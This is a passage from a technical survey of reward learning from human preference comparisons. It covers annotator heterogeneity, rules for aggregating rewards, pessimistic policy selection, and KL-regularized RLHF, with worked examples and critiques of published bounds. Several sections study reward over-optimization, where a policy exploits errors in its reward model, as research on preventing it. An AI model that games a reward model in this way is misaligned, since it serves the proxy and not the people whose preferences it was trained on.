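The fraction is the sampling error, which grows with the number of clusters. D measures how much an annotator's choices differ from those of their cluster. It is the largest difference between the average log-likelihoods of the two sets of choices under any allowed reward. D doesn't shrink as labels are added, though using more clusters can reduce it.

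The sampling part of the bound scales as the number of comparisons per annotator to the power −1/4, so halving it takes about 16 times as many comparisons from each annotator. Park and colleagues attribute this slow rate mainly to having to cover every possible assignment of annotators to clusters.

When clusters are well separated, assigning annotators to them is much easier than this suggests. Suppose two clusters with known rewards disagree about every pair, with a reward difference of +1 in one cluster and −1 in the other. Twenty comparisons then put an annotator in the right cluster 98% of the time. Once the assignments are right, each cluster's reward is an ordinary fit to all its members' labels, so its error depends on the cluster's total number of comparisons instead of m.

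### A separate reward in a shared subspace

A more flexible model gives every annotator their own parameter but restricts all of them to a k-dimensional subspace:

$$\theta_j = U\alpha_j.$$

The matrix U has d rows and k orthonormal columns and is shared by all annotators, while $\alpha_j$ contains k weights for annotator j. U reduces the original features to k features that matter to people, and annotators differ in how they weigh them.

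Zhong and colleagues fit U and all the $\alpha_j$ jointly by maximum likelihood. With probability at least 1−δ, every annotator's error satisfies

$$\|\hat\theta_j-\theta_j^*\|_{\Sigma_j} \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{k^2}{m}+\frac{d\,k^2\log d}{Mm}+\frac{\log(M/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $\Sigma_j$ is the data covariance of that annotator's own comparisons. The term k²/m is the cost of placing one annotator within the subspace, and only that annotator's labels reduce it. The term with Mm in the denominator is the cost of learning the subspace, which everyone's labels reduce. The logarithm of M/δ makes the bound hold for all annotators at once.

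Park and colleagues bound the learned policies' loss of reward. For a linear representation, their bound has the same two error terms, up to logarithmic factors. It also states the curvature constant γ explicitly, whereas Zhong and colleagues include it in their overall constant. Both terms are multiplied by 1/γ² outside the square root, and this factor is about 3,200 for reward differences of up to ±4.

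The bound of Zhong and colleagues has two important conditions. Annotators' weights must vary substantially in all k directions, so a consideration that matters only to a small minority may be hard to recover. Each annotator must also provide many more than d + log(M/δ) comparisons. With d = 4,096 features, the bound doesn't cover annotators who give a few hundred labels each, although sharing a subspace could help them most.

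When the theorem applies, its advantage over separate fits depends on the number of annotators, M. Ignoring constants and the logarithm of M/δ, it replaces d = 4,096 with 25 + 852,000/M when k = 5, which is an improvement only with more than about 209 annotators. The bound is probably loose, since the lower bounds in both papers are of order $\sqrt{k/m}$, without the extra factor of $\sqrt k$ in the placement term.

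### How many comparisons each annotator must give

At the other extreme, each annotator gets a separate fit that uses only their own labels. The maximum-likelihood bound then applies with m in place of n, and with δ/M in place of δ if it must hold for all M annotators at once.

Counting free weights gives a rough comparison of the models. In large samples, the average squared error of an efficient fit is about the number of free weights divided by the number of comparisons times the average slope. A rank-k model has k(d + M − k) free weights, and a shared θ with estimated reliabilities is the case k = 1. With the earlier average slope of 0.177, an error of 0.5 takes about 23 comparisons per free weight. For d = 4,096, each annotator would have to give this many comparisons:

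| Model | 100 annotators | 1,000 annotators | 10,000 annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared θ, known reliabilities | 930 | 93 | 9 |
| Shared θ, estimated reliabilities | 950 | 115 | 32 |
| Five clusters, correct assignments | 4,600 | 460 | 46 |
| Shared subspace, k = 5 | 4,700 | 580 | 160 |
| Separate fits | 93,000 | 93,000 | 93,000 |

These figures assume that the model is correct and that the optimizer finds the best fit, and they aren't guarantees. With 1,000 annotators, a shared subspace takes about 160 times fewer labels per person than separate fits. Most of those labels go towards learning the subspace. Someone who joins after it is known has only five weights to estimate, which takes about 113 comparisons. Park and colleagues prove a bound for fitting a newcomer's weights while holding the learned representation fixed.

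Annotators' characteristics, when available, can replace some of these labels. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Lee, Sun and Liu, 2024) models the reward as $u^\top\Theta\,\phi(s,a)$, where $u$ is a vector of characteristics and $\Theta$ is a matrix of rank $k$. Several of the models above are special cases. A constant $u$ gives one reward for everyone, and a reliability that is linear in $u$ gives a $\Theta$ of rank 1. If $u$ only identifies the annotator, the result is the subspace model.

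Their algorithm estimates the subspaces from part of the data by gradient descent on two factors of Θ. It then rotates the features to align with the subspaces, drops a block of weights that should be close to zero, and fits a logistic regression to the remaining data. With 20 characteristics, 4,096 features and k = 5, this reduces 81,920 weights to 20,555. The bound on suboptimality is of order

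$$\sqrt{\frac{(d_u+d)\,k+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $d_u$ is the number of characteristics. Without the rank restriction, $(d_u+d)k$ becomes $d_u d$.

The theory again requires a starting point close to the truth. Lee, Sun and Liu suggest the unrestricted maximum-likelihood fit, but with 81,920 weights and fewer than about 164,000 comparisons, that fit probably has no finite solution. The model can predict a new person's rewards without any labels from them, but it predicts the same rewards for everyone with the same characteristics, so pooling bias returns within any group whose members disagree.

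### Tests of the models

Zhong and colleagues tested the subspace model on simulated labels from 24 parties in three clusters, with d = 24 and k = 3. They compared it with separate fits and with two pooled fits, one weighting labels equally and the other weighting parties equally. The joint fit produced the best policies at every sample size from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party. Separate fits improved with more data, while both pooled fits kept a large gap. Based on the number of weights, the joint fit's typical error should be about half that of separate fits. Even the smallest dataset had about six comparisons per feature for each party, so the simulation didn't test the sparse data typical of preference datasets.

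Lee, Sun and Liu also report smaller losses than with the unrestricted fit, both in simulations and on PersonalLLM, a benchmark in which reward models supply the differing preferences.

Park and colleagues trained reward models on human labels from the five most active annotators in a dataset of summary comparisons, with 5,373 training comparisons per annotator, using GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B. With Llama 3, both personalized and two-cluster rewards predicted held-out choices significantly better than a pooled reward (p < 0.006) when training also updated the last 30% of the language model's layers. Personalized rewards did worse when the language model was frozen, the case the linear theory covers.

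Sample size may explain part of that result. Both language models have 4,096-dimensional hidden states. If each annotator's reward uses all 4,096 features, 5,373 comparisons are fewer than the roughly 8,192 at which an unpenalized fit starts to have a finite solution. The experiment also provides little evidence about annotators who give only a few labels. Five people are too few to learn a subspace that would serve a wider population.

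### Standard errors when one person gives many labels

If each annotator has their own θ, the labels from one annotator can be independent given that θ. In a pooled fit they are correlated, because the same preferences affect all of them. If the annotators are a sample from a larger population, treating the labels as independent makes the standard errors too small.

In the earlier example, half the annotators see a reward difference of 2 between the pair and half see none, so two labels from the same annotator have a correlation of 0.17. With 1,000 labels from 1,000 people, the standard error of the pooled log odds is 0.068. It rises to 0.14 with 20 labels from each of 50 people, and to 0.29 with 100 labels from each of 10 people. However many labels one person gives on this pair, they give less information about the pooled log odds than six labels from different people.

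With many features, suppose that annotators' parameters vary around their average with covariance Ω and that the variation is small. If H is the Fisher information per comparison, the pooled estimate has variance of about

$$\frac{H^{-1}}{Mm}+\frac{\Omega}{M}.$$

Collecting more labels per person reduces only the part of the variance that depends on m, while adding people reduces both parts. How much disagreement raises the variance depends on how many directions people disagree in. Suppose the features are uncorrelated with equal variances, personal deviations change reward differences by a root mean square of 1, and each annotator gives 200 labels. If the disagreement is spread evenly over 4,096 directions, it raises the variance by only 1%. If it is concentrated in five directions, the variance in those directions is eight times what the usual formula gives. Standard errors from the usual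 formula are therefore most misleading when disagreement is low-rank, which is also when personalized rewards are easy to learn.

The sandwich variance handles this if the analyst groups the labels by annotator, as with rankings. It needs a reasonable number of annotators because each one counts as a single observation. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, study datasets where each user gives many labels, but the statistical part of their error bounds depends only on the total number of labels. This is justified if all users share θ*, as they assume, but not for a pooled fit to people who disagree.

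If the goal is only to describe the annotators who took part, their differences don't add sampling error. In the two-group example, the usual formula then gives intervals that are slightly too wide, because it treats differences between annotators as noise.

### Combining the rewards

A set of estimated rewards doesn't determine what a single policy should do. Someone must choose an aggregation rule. Zhong and colleagues analyse three: maximizing the average reward (utilitarian), the lowest reward (egalitarian) or the geometric mean (Nash). Park and colleagues use a family that includes the average and the minimum,

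$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r_1,\dots,r_M)=\frac1\alpha\log\left(\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M e^{\alpha r_j}\right).$$

It approaches the average as α goes to 0, the minimum as α goes to −∞ and the maximum as α goes to +∞.

To see how the choice matters, add a response a3 with features (0.4, 0.4) to the running example with its two groups of annotators.

| Response | Reward for θ = (2, 0) | Reward for θ = (0, 1) | Average | α = −1 | Minimum |
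|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.57 | 0 |
| a2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0 |
| a3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.4 |

The average favours a1 and the minimum favours a3. With α = −1, a3 wins narrowly.

The rules also depend on quantities that comparisons can't determine. Adding 1 to all the second group's rewards changes no choice probability, but the egalitarian choice becomes a1. The geometric mean requires positive rewards, so Zhong and colleagues add a constant $C_0$ to everyone's rewards. In this example, the Nash rule chooses a3 if $C_0$ = 0.2 and a1 if $C_0$ = 1. Adding constants doesn't affect the utilitarian choice, but the scale of each person's rewards does. If the second group chose more consistently, so that their fitted rewards tripled, a2 would have the highest average. The data can't show whether those people care more or choose less noisily.

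The statistical rate is the same under all three rules. For each, Zhong and colleagues bound the suboptimality by the subspace error bound times a coverage factor for the least well-covered party. The average and the minimum can't change by more than the largest error in any one person's value, and neither can $\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha$ for any α. The geometric mean is more sensitive when some values are close to zero. It can multiply the error by up to $(C_0+BL)/(C_0-BL)$, which is 21 when $C_0$ is 10% above its minimum of BL.

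Rules with the same rate can still differ in how easy they are to apply. Independent errors in estimating individual annotators' values partly cancel in an average, but the minimum tends to select the annotator whose value is most underestimated. If 1,000 people have the same true value and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation 0.5, the lowest estimate will be about 1.6 too low on average.

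Zhong and colleagues also consider a method that avoids rewards and their arbitrary zeros and scales. They average the parties' choice rates for each pair of responses and look for a von Neumann winner, a random mixture of responses that has at least an even chance of being preferred to any alternative. Such a mixture exists even when preferences form a cycle. But the method has no features to share information between prompts, so it needs comparisons for each prompt, and its error bound grows in proportion to the number of possible responses.

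Any rule for combining annotators' answers can also give them a reason to misreport. In an example from Park and colleagues, annotators state probabilities instead of making choices. The rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each of two responses and rescales these to add up to 1. If one annotator gives the first response 60% and all the others give it 20%, the combined figure is 33%. By claiming 87% instead, the lone annotator can raise the combined figure to the 60% they wanted. Park and colleagues design charges that make honest reporting optimal, but these work only if developers can impose them on annotators. The error bounds assume that annotators answer honestly.

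## From reward error to the loss of a greedy policy

For each prompt, a greedy policy gives the response with the highest estimated reward, $\hat\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \langle\hat\theta, \phi(s,a)\rangle$. Its suboptimality is the true reward it loses, on average over prompts, compared with the policy π* that always gives the truly best response:

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\langle\theta^*, \phi(s,\pi^*(s)) - \phi(s,\hat\pi(s))\rangle\big].$$

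RLHF rarely trains a language model all the way to the greedy policy. But best-of-N sampling is greedy over the N responses it generates, because it keeps the one with the highest estimated reward.

### The simple bound

Let g be the average of $\phi(s,\pi^*(s)) - \phi(s,\hat\pi(s))$ over prompts, so the suboptimality is ⟨θ*, g⟩. The greedy policy maximizes estimated reward, which means that ⟨θ̂, g⟩ ≤ 0. Subtracting this term can only raise the total, and Cauchy–Schwarz then gives

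$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi) \le \langle\theta^*-\hat\theta, g\rangle \le \|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I}\,\|g\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

In the running example, the only likely mistake is choosing a2 instead of a1, which gives a loss of 0.5. The bound on this loss is 1.06. The expected loss is only about 0.006, because the fit ranks a2 first in about 1% of datasets.

For any fixed vector v, the length of g is at most the length of $\mathbb{E}_s\phi(s,\pi^*(s)) - v$ plus the length of $\mathbb{E}_s\phi(s,\hat\pi(s)) - v$. The first length depends only on how well the data cover the best policy. The second depends on which responses the learned policy chooses under the fitted reward. Because the learned policy maximizes that reward, it favours responses whose reward the fit overestimates.

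Suppose one response has a true reward of 1, which the data determine almost exactly. Another 100 responses have a true reward of 0, and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard error of 0.5. Each of the 100 has only a 2.3% chance of being estimated above the best response. But the highest of the 100 estimates averages 1.25, and the greedy policy picks one of these responses 90% of the time. If we subtract two standard errors from every estimate before choosing, the failure rate falls to about 0.3%.

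*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) describes a smaller case with two responses, one of which has a slightly higher estimated reward but far more uncertainty. The greedy policy chooses that response because it treats both estimates as exact.

This problem is mild when the comparisons cover every response. Under an optimal design, every pair in the pool has length at most √d, so the simple bound holds whichever responses the greedy policy chooses. The rest of this section is about datasets without this coverage.

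### A dataset on which the greedy policy never improves

Theorem 3.9 of Zhu and colleagues gives an example where more data doesn't help. It has one prompt and four responses, called b1 to b4 to distinguish them from those in the running example. The true parameter is θ* = (−1, 0.1, 0.9). Annotators make n−1 comparisons of b1 with b2 and one of b2 with b3. They never see b4, the best response.

| Response | Features | True reward | Length measured from b3 | Length measured from b2 |
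|---|---|---|---|---|
| b1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | about √n | about 1 |
| b2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | √n | 0 |
| b3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | √n |
| b4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | about 1 | about √n |

(The third feature is zero for every response. It is there only so that θ* can satisfy the paper's sum-to-zero constraint.)

The many comparisons of b1 with b2 determine the second weight. Only the single comparison of b2 with b3 gives information about the first weight, and b2 wins it with probability σ(−1) ≈ 27%. If b2 wins, the fit makes the first weight positive, usually as large as the limit B = 2 on the length of θ allows. Then b1 appears better than b4, and b2 better than b3, so the greedy policy chooses b1 or b2 and loses 1 or 1.1.

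More comparisons of b1 with b2 cannot correct this. As n grows, the expected suboptimality approaches 0.27, since the policy loses 1 whenever that one label is misleading. Zhu and colleagues prove a looser lower bound of 0.1. Their proof covers n above 500, but the theorem also holds for smaller n, where a misleading label still gives a positive first weight at least 97% of the time.

The error can be small in the data norm even when the failure occurs. After a misleading label, the reward model is accurate on almost every pair in the dataset, but it gives its highest score to one of the two worst responses. The estimated first weight is about 1.36 instead of −1. This error affects only one of the n comparisons, so it adds about 2.36/√n to the data norm, or 0.075 when n = 1,000.

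### Pessimism

Pessimism replaces each policy's estimated value with a lower confidence bound. The algorithm of Zhu and colleagues works as follows:

1. Fit θ̂ by maximum likelihood and compute Σ.
2. Choose δ and λ, and take the radius ρ from the error bound, so that the confidence ellipsoid around θ̂ contains θ* with probability at least 1−δ.
3. Choose a reference vector v.
4. For each candidate policy π, compute $g_\pi = \mathbb{E}_s[\phi(s,\pi(s))] - v$ and the pessimistic value
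$$\hat J(\pi) = \langle\hat\theta, g_\pi\rangle - \rho\,\|g_\pi\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$
5. Return the policy $\hat\pi_{\mathrm{PE}}$ with the highest pessimistic value.

The pessimistic value is the lowest value of ⟨θ, g_π⟩ for any θ in the ellipsoid. (The original algorithm also requires θ to have length at most B. Dropping this requirement can only lower the pessimistic value, and the guarantee still holds.)

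Theorem 3.2 states that, with probability at least 1−δ,

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi_{\mathrm{PE}}) \le 2\rho\,\big\|\mathbb{E}_s[\phi(s,\pi^*(s))] - v\big\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}.$$

In the printed version, the unspecified constant C in the radius absorbs the factor of 2.

For the proof, let J(π) = ⟨θ*, g_π⟩ be the true value measured from v. Subtracting v shifts every policy's value equally, so the suboptimality is

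$$\big[J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\pi^*)\big] + \big[\hat J(\pi^*) - \hat J(\hat\pi_{\mathrm{PE}})\big] + \big[\hat J(\hat\pi_{\mathrm{PE}}) - J(\hat\pi_{\mathrm{PE}})\big].$$

The second difference is at most zero because the algorithm chose the policy with the highest pessimistic value. The third is at most zero whenever the ellipsoid contains θ*, because the pessimistic value is then at most the true value for every policy at once. The first difference equals $\langle\theta^*-\hat\theta, g_{\pi^*}\rangle$ plus the penalty on π*. Both terms are at most ρ times the length of $g_{\pi^*}$, which gives the theorem.

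The bound no longer depends on the learned policy. With the greedy policy, the third difference would be the amount by which the fitted reward overestimates that policy's value, and nothing limits this amount when the data cover the policy poorly. Under pessimism, an overestimated response can be chosen only if its estimate exceeds the others by more than its extra uncertainty. The data therefore need to cover only the best policy, a condition called single-policy coverage in offline reinforcement learning.

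The data don't have to cover the best policy, π*. The same proof works with any other policy in its place, so the guarantee still holds relative to the best policy the data do cover.

In the running example, with v equal to the features of a0 and the radius of 0.32, the pessimistic values of a0, a1 and a2 are 0, 0.66 and −0.52. The algorithm chooses a1, and by the theorem its loss is at most 0.67.

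Any valid bound on the data norm, including the bounds for rankings, can be used as the radius. Zhu and colleagues also extend the theorem to comparisons of whole trajectories when the developer knows how the environment responds to actions. If annotators instead judge single actions by the reward that would follow if all later actions were optimal, the ellipsoid bounds only the value of the optimal policy. Pessimism requires a lower bound on the value of every policy, and they leave that case open.

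### The reference vector

The vector v keeps the penalty from counting uncertainty about features that all the responses share. In the earlier example with features (1, 1) and (1, 0) and λ = 0.01, choosing v = (1, 0) instead of v = 0 cuts the first response's length from 10.05 to 0.995, which makes its guarantee ten times tighter.

Zhu and colleagues say that subtracting v leaves the induced policy unchanged. This is true of the greedy policy but not of the pessimistic one, because v determines which response receives no penalty. As a rule of thumb, they suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

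Setting v to the most common feature vector fails in the paper's counterexample. The proof uses v = 0, the feature vector of b3. With δ = 0.05, and γ evaluated at a reward difference of 2, the explicit radius is 17.1/√n. The penalties on b1 and b2 are then at least 17.1, far more than any reward the limit on θ allows, so the algorithm always chooses b3 or b4 and loses at most 0.1. But the most common feature vector is that of b2, which appears in every comparison. With this v, the penalties of at least 17.1 fall on b3 and b4, so the algorithm chooses b1 or b2 for every n and every set of labels, which is worse than the greedy policy.

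A safer choice of v is the average feature vector, over the same prompts, of a policy the developer trusts, such as the starting model. Features that depend only on the prompt then cancel. This reference policy has a pessimistic value of zero, so if it is among the candidates, the returned policy has a pessimistic value of at least zero. With probability at least 1−δ, the returned policy is therefore no worse than the reference policy under the true reward. This holds even if v was chosen after seeing the labels, because the ellipsoid bounds the error in every direction at once.

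### The lower bound and the simulation

Theorem 3.10 shows that the rate can't be improved in general. Consider all problems in which the best policy's length, with v = 0, is at most κ. For d > 6, κ ≥ 2 and n at least a constant times dκ², some feature map makes the worst-case suboptimality of every method at least a constant times

$$\kappa\sqrt{d/n}.$$

The proof uses d/3 prompts, each with a familiar response and one that annotators rarely see. The rare response has a reward either higher or lower than the familiar one's, by an amount of order κ√(d/n). The data contain too few comparisons of the rare response to determine which, so any method selects the worse response on a constant fraction of the prompts.

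Pessimism matches this rate if we treat the reward scale, and therefore γ, as a constant. The greedy policy doesn't, because the best response in the counterexample has length of only √(n/(n−1)), and the greedy loss never goes to zero. (The paper gives this length as n/(n−1), without the square root, which makes no difference to the conclusion.)

Zhu and colleagues simulated their counterexample with n from 10 to 500 and 100 repetitions at each size. The maximum-likelihood error shrank in the data norm, but the greedy policy stayed bad, while the pessimistic policy's suboptimality fell towards zero. With v = 0 and the explicit radius, the pessimistic policy's suboptimality would have stayed at 0.1 throughout, because b4 overtakes b3 only at about 29,000 comparisons, so they must have used a smaller radius than the proof justifies or a different reference vector.

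### When pessimism chooses worse

Pessimism makes a policy less likely to choose overestimated responses, but also less likely to choose good responses with little data. Suppose we swap the counts in the running example, so that annotators make 100 comparisons of a1 with a0 and 900 of a2 with a0. The greedy policy still chooses the best response, a1, in about 98% of datasets. With v equal to the features of a0, the typical pessimistic values are −0.01 for a1 and 0.16 for a2, so the pessimistic policy usually chooses a2 and loses 0.5. This loss is within the theorem's bound, which is 2.0 here.

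*A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues) gives an example where both methods fail. Annotators always choose the better of two responses, but the best of the three responses appears in very few comparisons. Given a limit on the length of θ, the likelihood is highest when θ separates the frequently compared pair as far as possible, which puts the second-best response first. The best response also gets the larger penalty, so pessimism keeps the wrong order. The paper's own method, which requires the reward to agree with every observed choice, finds the best response. It works here because the labels contain no noise, and a single misleading label would have the same effect on it as in the counterexample above.

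### Is the radius small enough to be useful?

On a given dataset, the pessimistic algorithm returns the reference policy if the radius is larger than $\|\hat\theta\|_\Sigma$, the root-mean-square estimated reward difference over the compared pairs. By Cauchy–Schwarz, a policy's estimated gain over the reference is at most $\|\hat\theta\|_\Sigma\,\|g_\pi\|_{\Sigma^{-1}}$, so no policy has a positive pessimistic value at such a radius.

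The earlier language-model dataset, with 50,000 comparisons and 4,096 features, fails this test. Its explicit radius is 8.3, while no estimated difference exceeds 4. If true differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, the radius becomes small enough only at about 1.5 million comparisons. The large-sample approximation gives a radius of 0.69 at 50,000 comparisons, and the root-mean-square estimated difference is about 1.65. Pessimism therefore becomes possible if we give up the finite-sample guarantee.

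The penalty's effect also depends on whether it applies to each response or to the whole policy. A pair of responses whose difference has a typical length of 64 gets a penalty of 0.69 × 64 = 44, which is larger than any plausible reward gain, so penalizing responses one at a time would reject nearly every change. The algorithm of Zhu and colleagues instead penalizes the length of the average difference, where most of what makes one response unusual cancels over many prompts.

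Suppose the reference policy always gives the first of two responses, the new policy gives whichever has the higher estimated reward, and the difference vectors are Gaussian. Over many prompts, the average difference between the two policies has a length of only 0.40. The estimated gain is 0.66 and the penalty is 0.28, which leaves a gain of at least 0.38. We can therefore be confident that the new policy is better overall, even if we aren't confident about its choice on any one prompt.

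The disadvantage is that the developer can no longer choose the best response to each prompt separately, because the penalty depends on all the prompts together. Fortunately, the gradient is simple. For a small change in the policy, the pessimistic value changes as if the reward weights were

$$\hat\theta - \rho\,\frac{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}g_\pi}{\|g_\pi\|_{(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}}},$$

the point in the ellipsoid where the current policy looks worst. A developer can run ordinary reinforcement learning with these weights and update them as the policy moves.

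### Last-layer penalties in language models

*Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to LLaMA 7B. Its method, AdvPO, uses the reward model's last hidden layer as φ and the average features of a set of reference responses as v. It combines the shifted weights above with a KL penalty, which also discourages moving far from the data. Computing the uncertainty takes about d² operations per response, or 17 million for 4,096 features, which is negligible compared with running the language model.

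AdvPO departs from the theory by summing φφᵀ over single responses instead of xxᵀ over compared pairs, so it can overstate coverage. For example, suppose annotators compare long answers only with long ones and short answers only with short ones. Length varies a great deal among the responses, so AdvPO treats it as well covered, but the comparisons contain no information about how much people value length.

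The second departure is that Zhang and colleagues tune the radius instead of calculating it. They try squared radii of 1, 5, 10 and 15 and keep the one that stabilizes the policy's uncertainty and gives the highest validation reward. Because their matrix is a sum and not an average, the comparable radius in the language-model example is ρ√n, or about 155 under the large-sample approximation, while their largest is about 3.9. The penalty therefore isn't a 95% confidence bound, though it may still be useful.

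The first test of AdvPO used a 13-billion-parameter reward model in place of human preferences. This model labelled the data for a smaller reward model, with 30% of the labels randomly corrupted. Ordinary training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, raised the smaller model's reward, while the larger model's reward rose and then fell. This decline didn't occur under AdvPO. The last-layer uncertainty also grew with the gap between the two rewards.

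They then trained on human preferences and compared the policies on 200 assistant dialogues and 100 summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and three people decided the cases where it was inconsistent or called a tie. The table gives the percentages of wins and losses, and the rest are ties.

| Comparison | Dialogues: won / lost | Summaries: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each response vs PPO | 33.5 / 27 | 50 / 30 |
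| AdvPO vs PPO | 31 / 20 | 75 / 18 |
| AdvPO vs penalty on each response | 36 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |
| AdvPO vs PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 25 | 55 / 39 |
| AdvPO vs AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 30.5 | 74 / 17 |

Penalizing the policy as a whole worked better than penalizing each response, as the calculation above suggests. But much of the large gain on summaries seems to come from the reference responses. When PPO also used them, AdvPO's lead shrank from 57 points to 16 (55 wins to 39 losses, p ≈ 0.12 in a sign test). On dialogues, AdvPO had 62 wins to PPO's 40 (p ≈ 0.04).

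Later work bases the penalty on other sources of uncertainty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a similar penalty, also with a reference vector, from the covariance of the starting model's responses. This penalty measures how unusual a response is for the starting model, not how much the annotators' comparisons reveal about the response. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) reviews methods that train several reward models and score each response by the lowest reward, or by the mean reward minus a multiple of the variance. It proposes replacing the single reward with a probability distribution and deriving the penalty from that distribution.

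Liu, Lu and Sun tested a version closer to the linear theory. Their pessimistic best-of-N policy scores each response by the lower end of its large-sample confidence interval, and they prove that the policy's suboptimality shrinks as 1/√n. Their bound, like Theorem 3.2, contains the length of the best responses' average feature vector. But their policy chooses separately for each prompt, so the three-difference argument instead gives the average of the vectors' lengths, which is never smaller. A valid ellipsoid for their 2,048 features also needs a multiplier of about 46, compared with 1.96 for a 95% interval on one response.

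The experiment used 128 generated answers to each of 805 prompts, with a separate 7-billion-parameter reward model as the judge. It compared pessimistic and ordinary versions of four best-of-N rules at five values of N. The pessimistic version scored higher in 17 of the 20 comparisons, although these aren't independent because they share prompts and answers. For plain best-of-N, the gain was between 0.7% and 2.2%.

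In the same results, this penalty did little to reduce over-optimization. As N, the number of answers to choose from, rose from 40 to 128, the ordinary policy's score fell from 295 to 244, and the pessimistic policy's fell from 300 to 250. A larger multiplier might have helped, but the penalty accounts only for sampling error in the weights. It can't correct a reward that isn't linear in the features, or one fitted to the preferences of people other than those the judge represents.

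## Suboptimality under a KL penalty

In RLHF, developers rarely maximize the estimated reward alone. They also charge the policy for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The penalized objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\,r^*(s,a) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big],$$

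where r* is the true reward and β > 0 is the price of divergence. Liu and colleagues give the usual reason for the penalty, which is that it discourages the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. It also changes how the policy's loss depends on the number of comparisons. (Most of the papers below write η for 1/β, but one writes η for β itself.)

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*_\beta(a\mid s) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r^*(s,a)/\beta}}{Z(s)}, \qquad Z(s) = \sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{r^*(s,a)/\beta}.$$

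Solving this for r* and substituting the result into the objective gives, for every policy π,

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\beta\log Z(s) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)\big].$$

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*_β. So the solution is the reference policy reweighted by exp(reward/β). DPO starts from this same formula. A reward term that depends only on the prompt cancels out of it.

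The learned policy $\hat\pi$ uses the same formula with the estimated reward. Its loss in the penalized objective is exactly $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_s\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta)$.

### The loss is a squared error

When the reward is linear, these policies are log-linear, and we can write the loss in terms of the parameter error. Let

$$A(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_s\log\sum_a \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\langle\theta,\phi(s,a)\rangle/\beta}.$$

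The gradient of A is the policy's average feature vector divided by β. Its second derivative is $\mathrm{Cov}_\theta/\beta^2$, where $\mathrm{Cov}_\theta$ is the covariance of the features among responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts, under the policy with parameter θ. Writing out the divergence gives

$$\mathbb{E}_s\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_\beta) = A(\theta^*) - A(\hat\theta) - \langle\nabla A(\hat\theta),\,\theta^*-\hat\theta\rangle,$$

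which is the gap between A and its tangent at $\hat\theta$. By Taylor's theorem, this gap is half the second derivative at some point $\tilde\theta$ on the line between $\hat\theta$ and θ*, applied to the error twice. Multiplying by β,

$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta) - J_\beta(\hat\pi) = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\tilde\theta}\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*).$$

The loss is the variance of the reward error under a policy between the learned one and the best one, divided by 2β. If the data cover that policy well, this variance is of the same order as the squared data norm, and the loss falls like d/(βn). The bound for greedy policies falls only like $\sqrt{d/n}$, because a small change in the estimates can make a greedy policy switch abruptly to a worse response. The penalized policy changes smoothly with the estimates, and near the maximum of a smooth objective, the loss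 from a small error is roughly proportional to the square of that error.

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) were the first to use this to prove a faster rate, in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*. Their lemma also covers nonlinear rewards. As printed, its equality omits a factor between 0 and 1 that approaches 1/2 as the error shrinks, but the inequality they then use is correct.

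### The running example

Let the reference policy choose a0, a1 and a2 with equal probability, and let β = 1. The best penalized policy then has probabilities 0.186, 0.506 and 0.307. Under this policy, the feature covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.250 & -0.156\\ -0.156 & 0.213\end{pmatrix}.$$

With 1,000 comparisons, the two weights have large-sample variances of 0.0057 and 0.0426, and their errors are independent. The expected loss is therefore

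$$\tfrac12\,(0.250\times0.0057 + 0.213\times0.0426) \approx 0.005.$$

With 10,000 comparisons, the suboptimality is about 0.0005. The reference policy's suboptimality is 0.082, so 1,000 comparisons are enough to achieve about 94% of the possible improvement.

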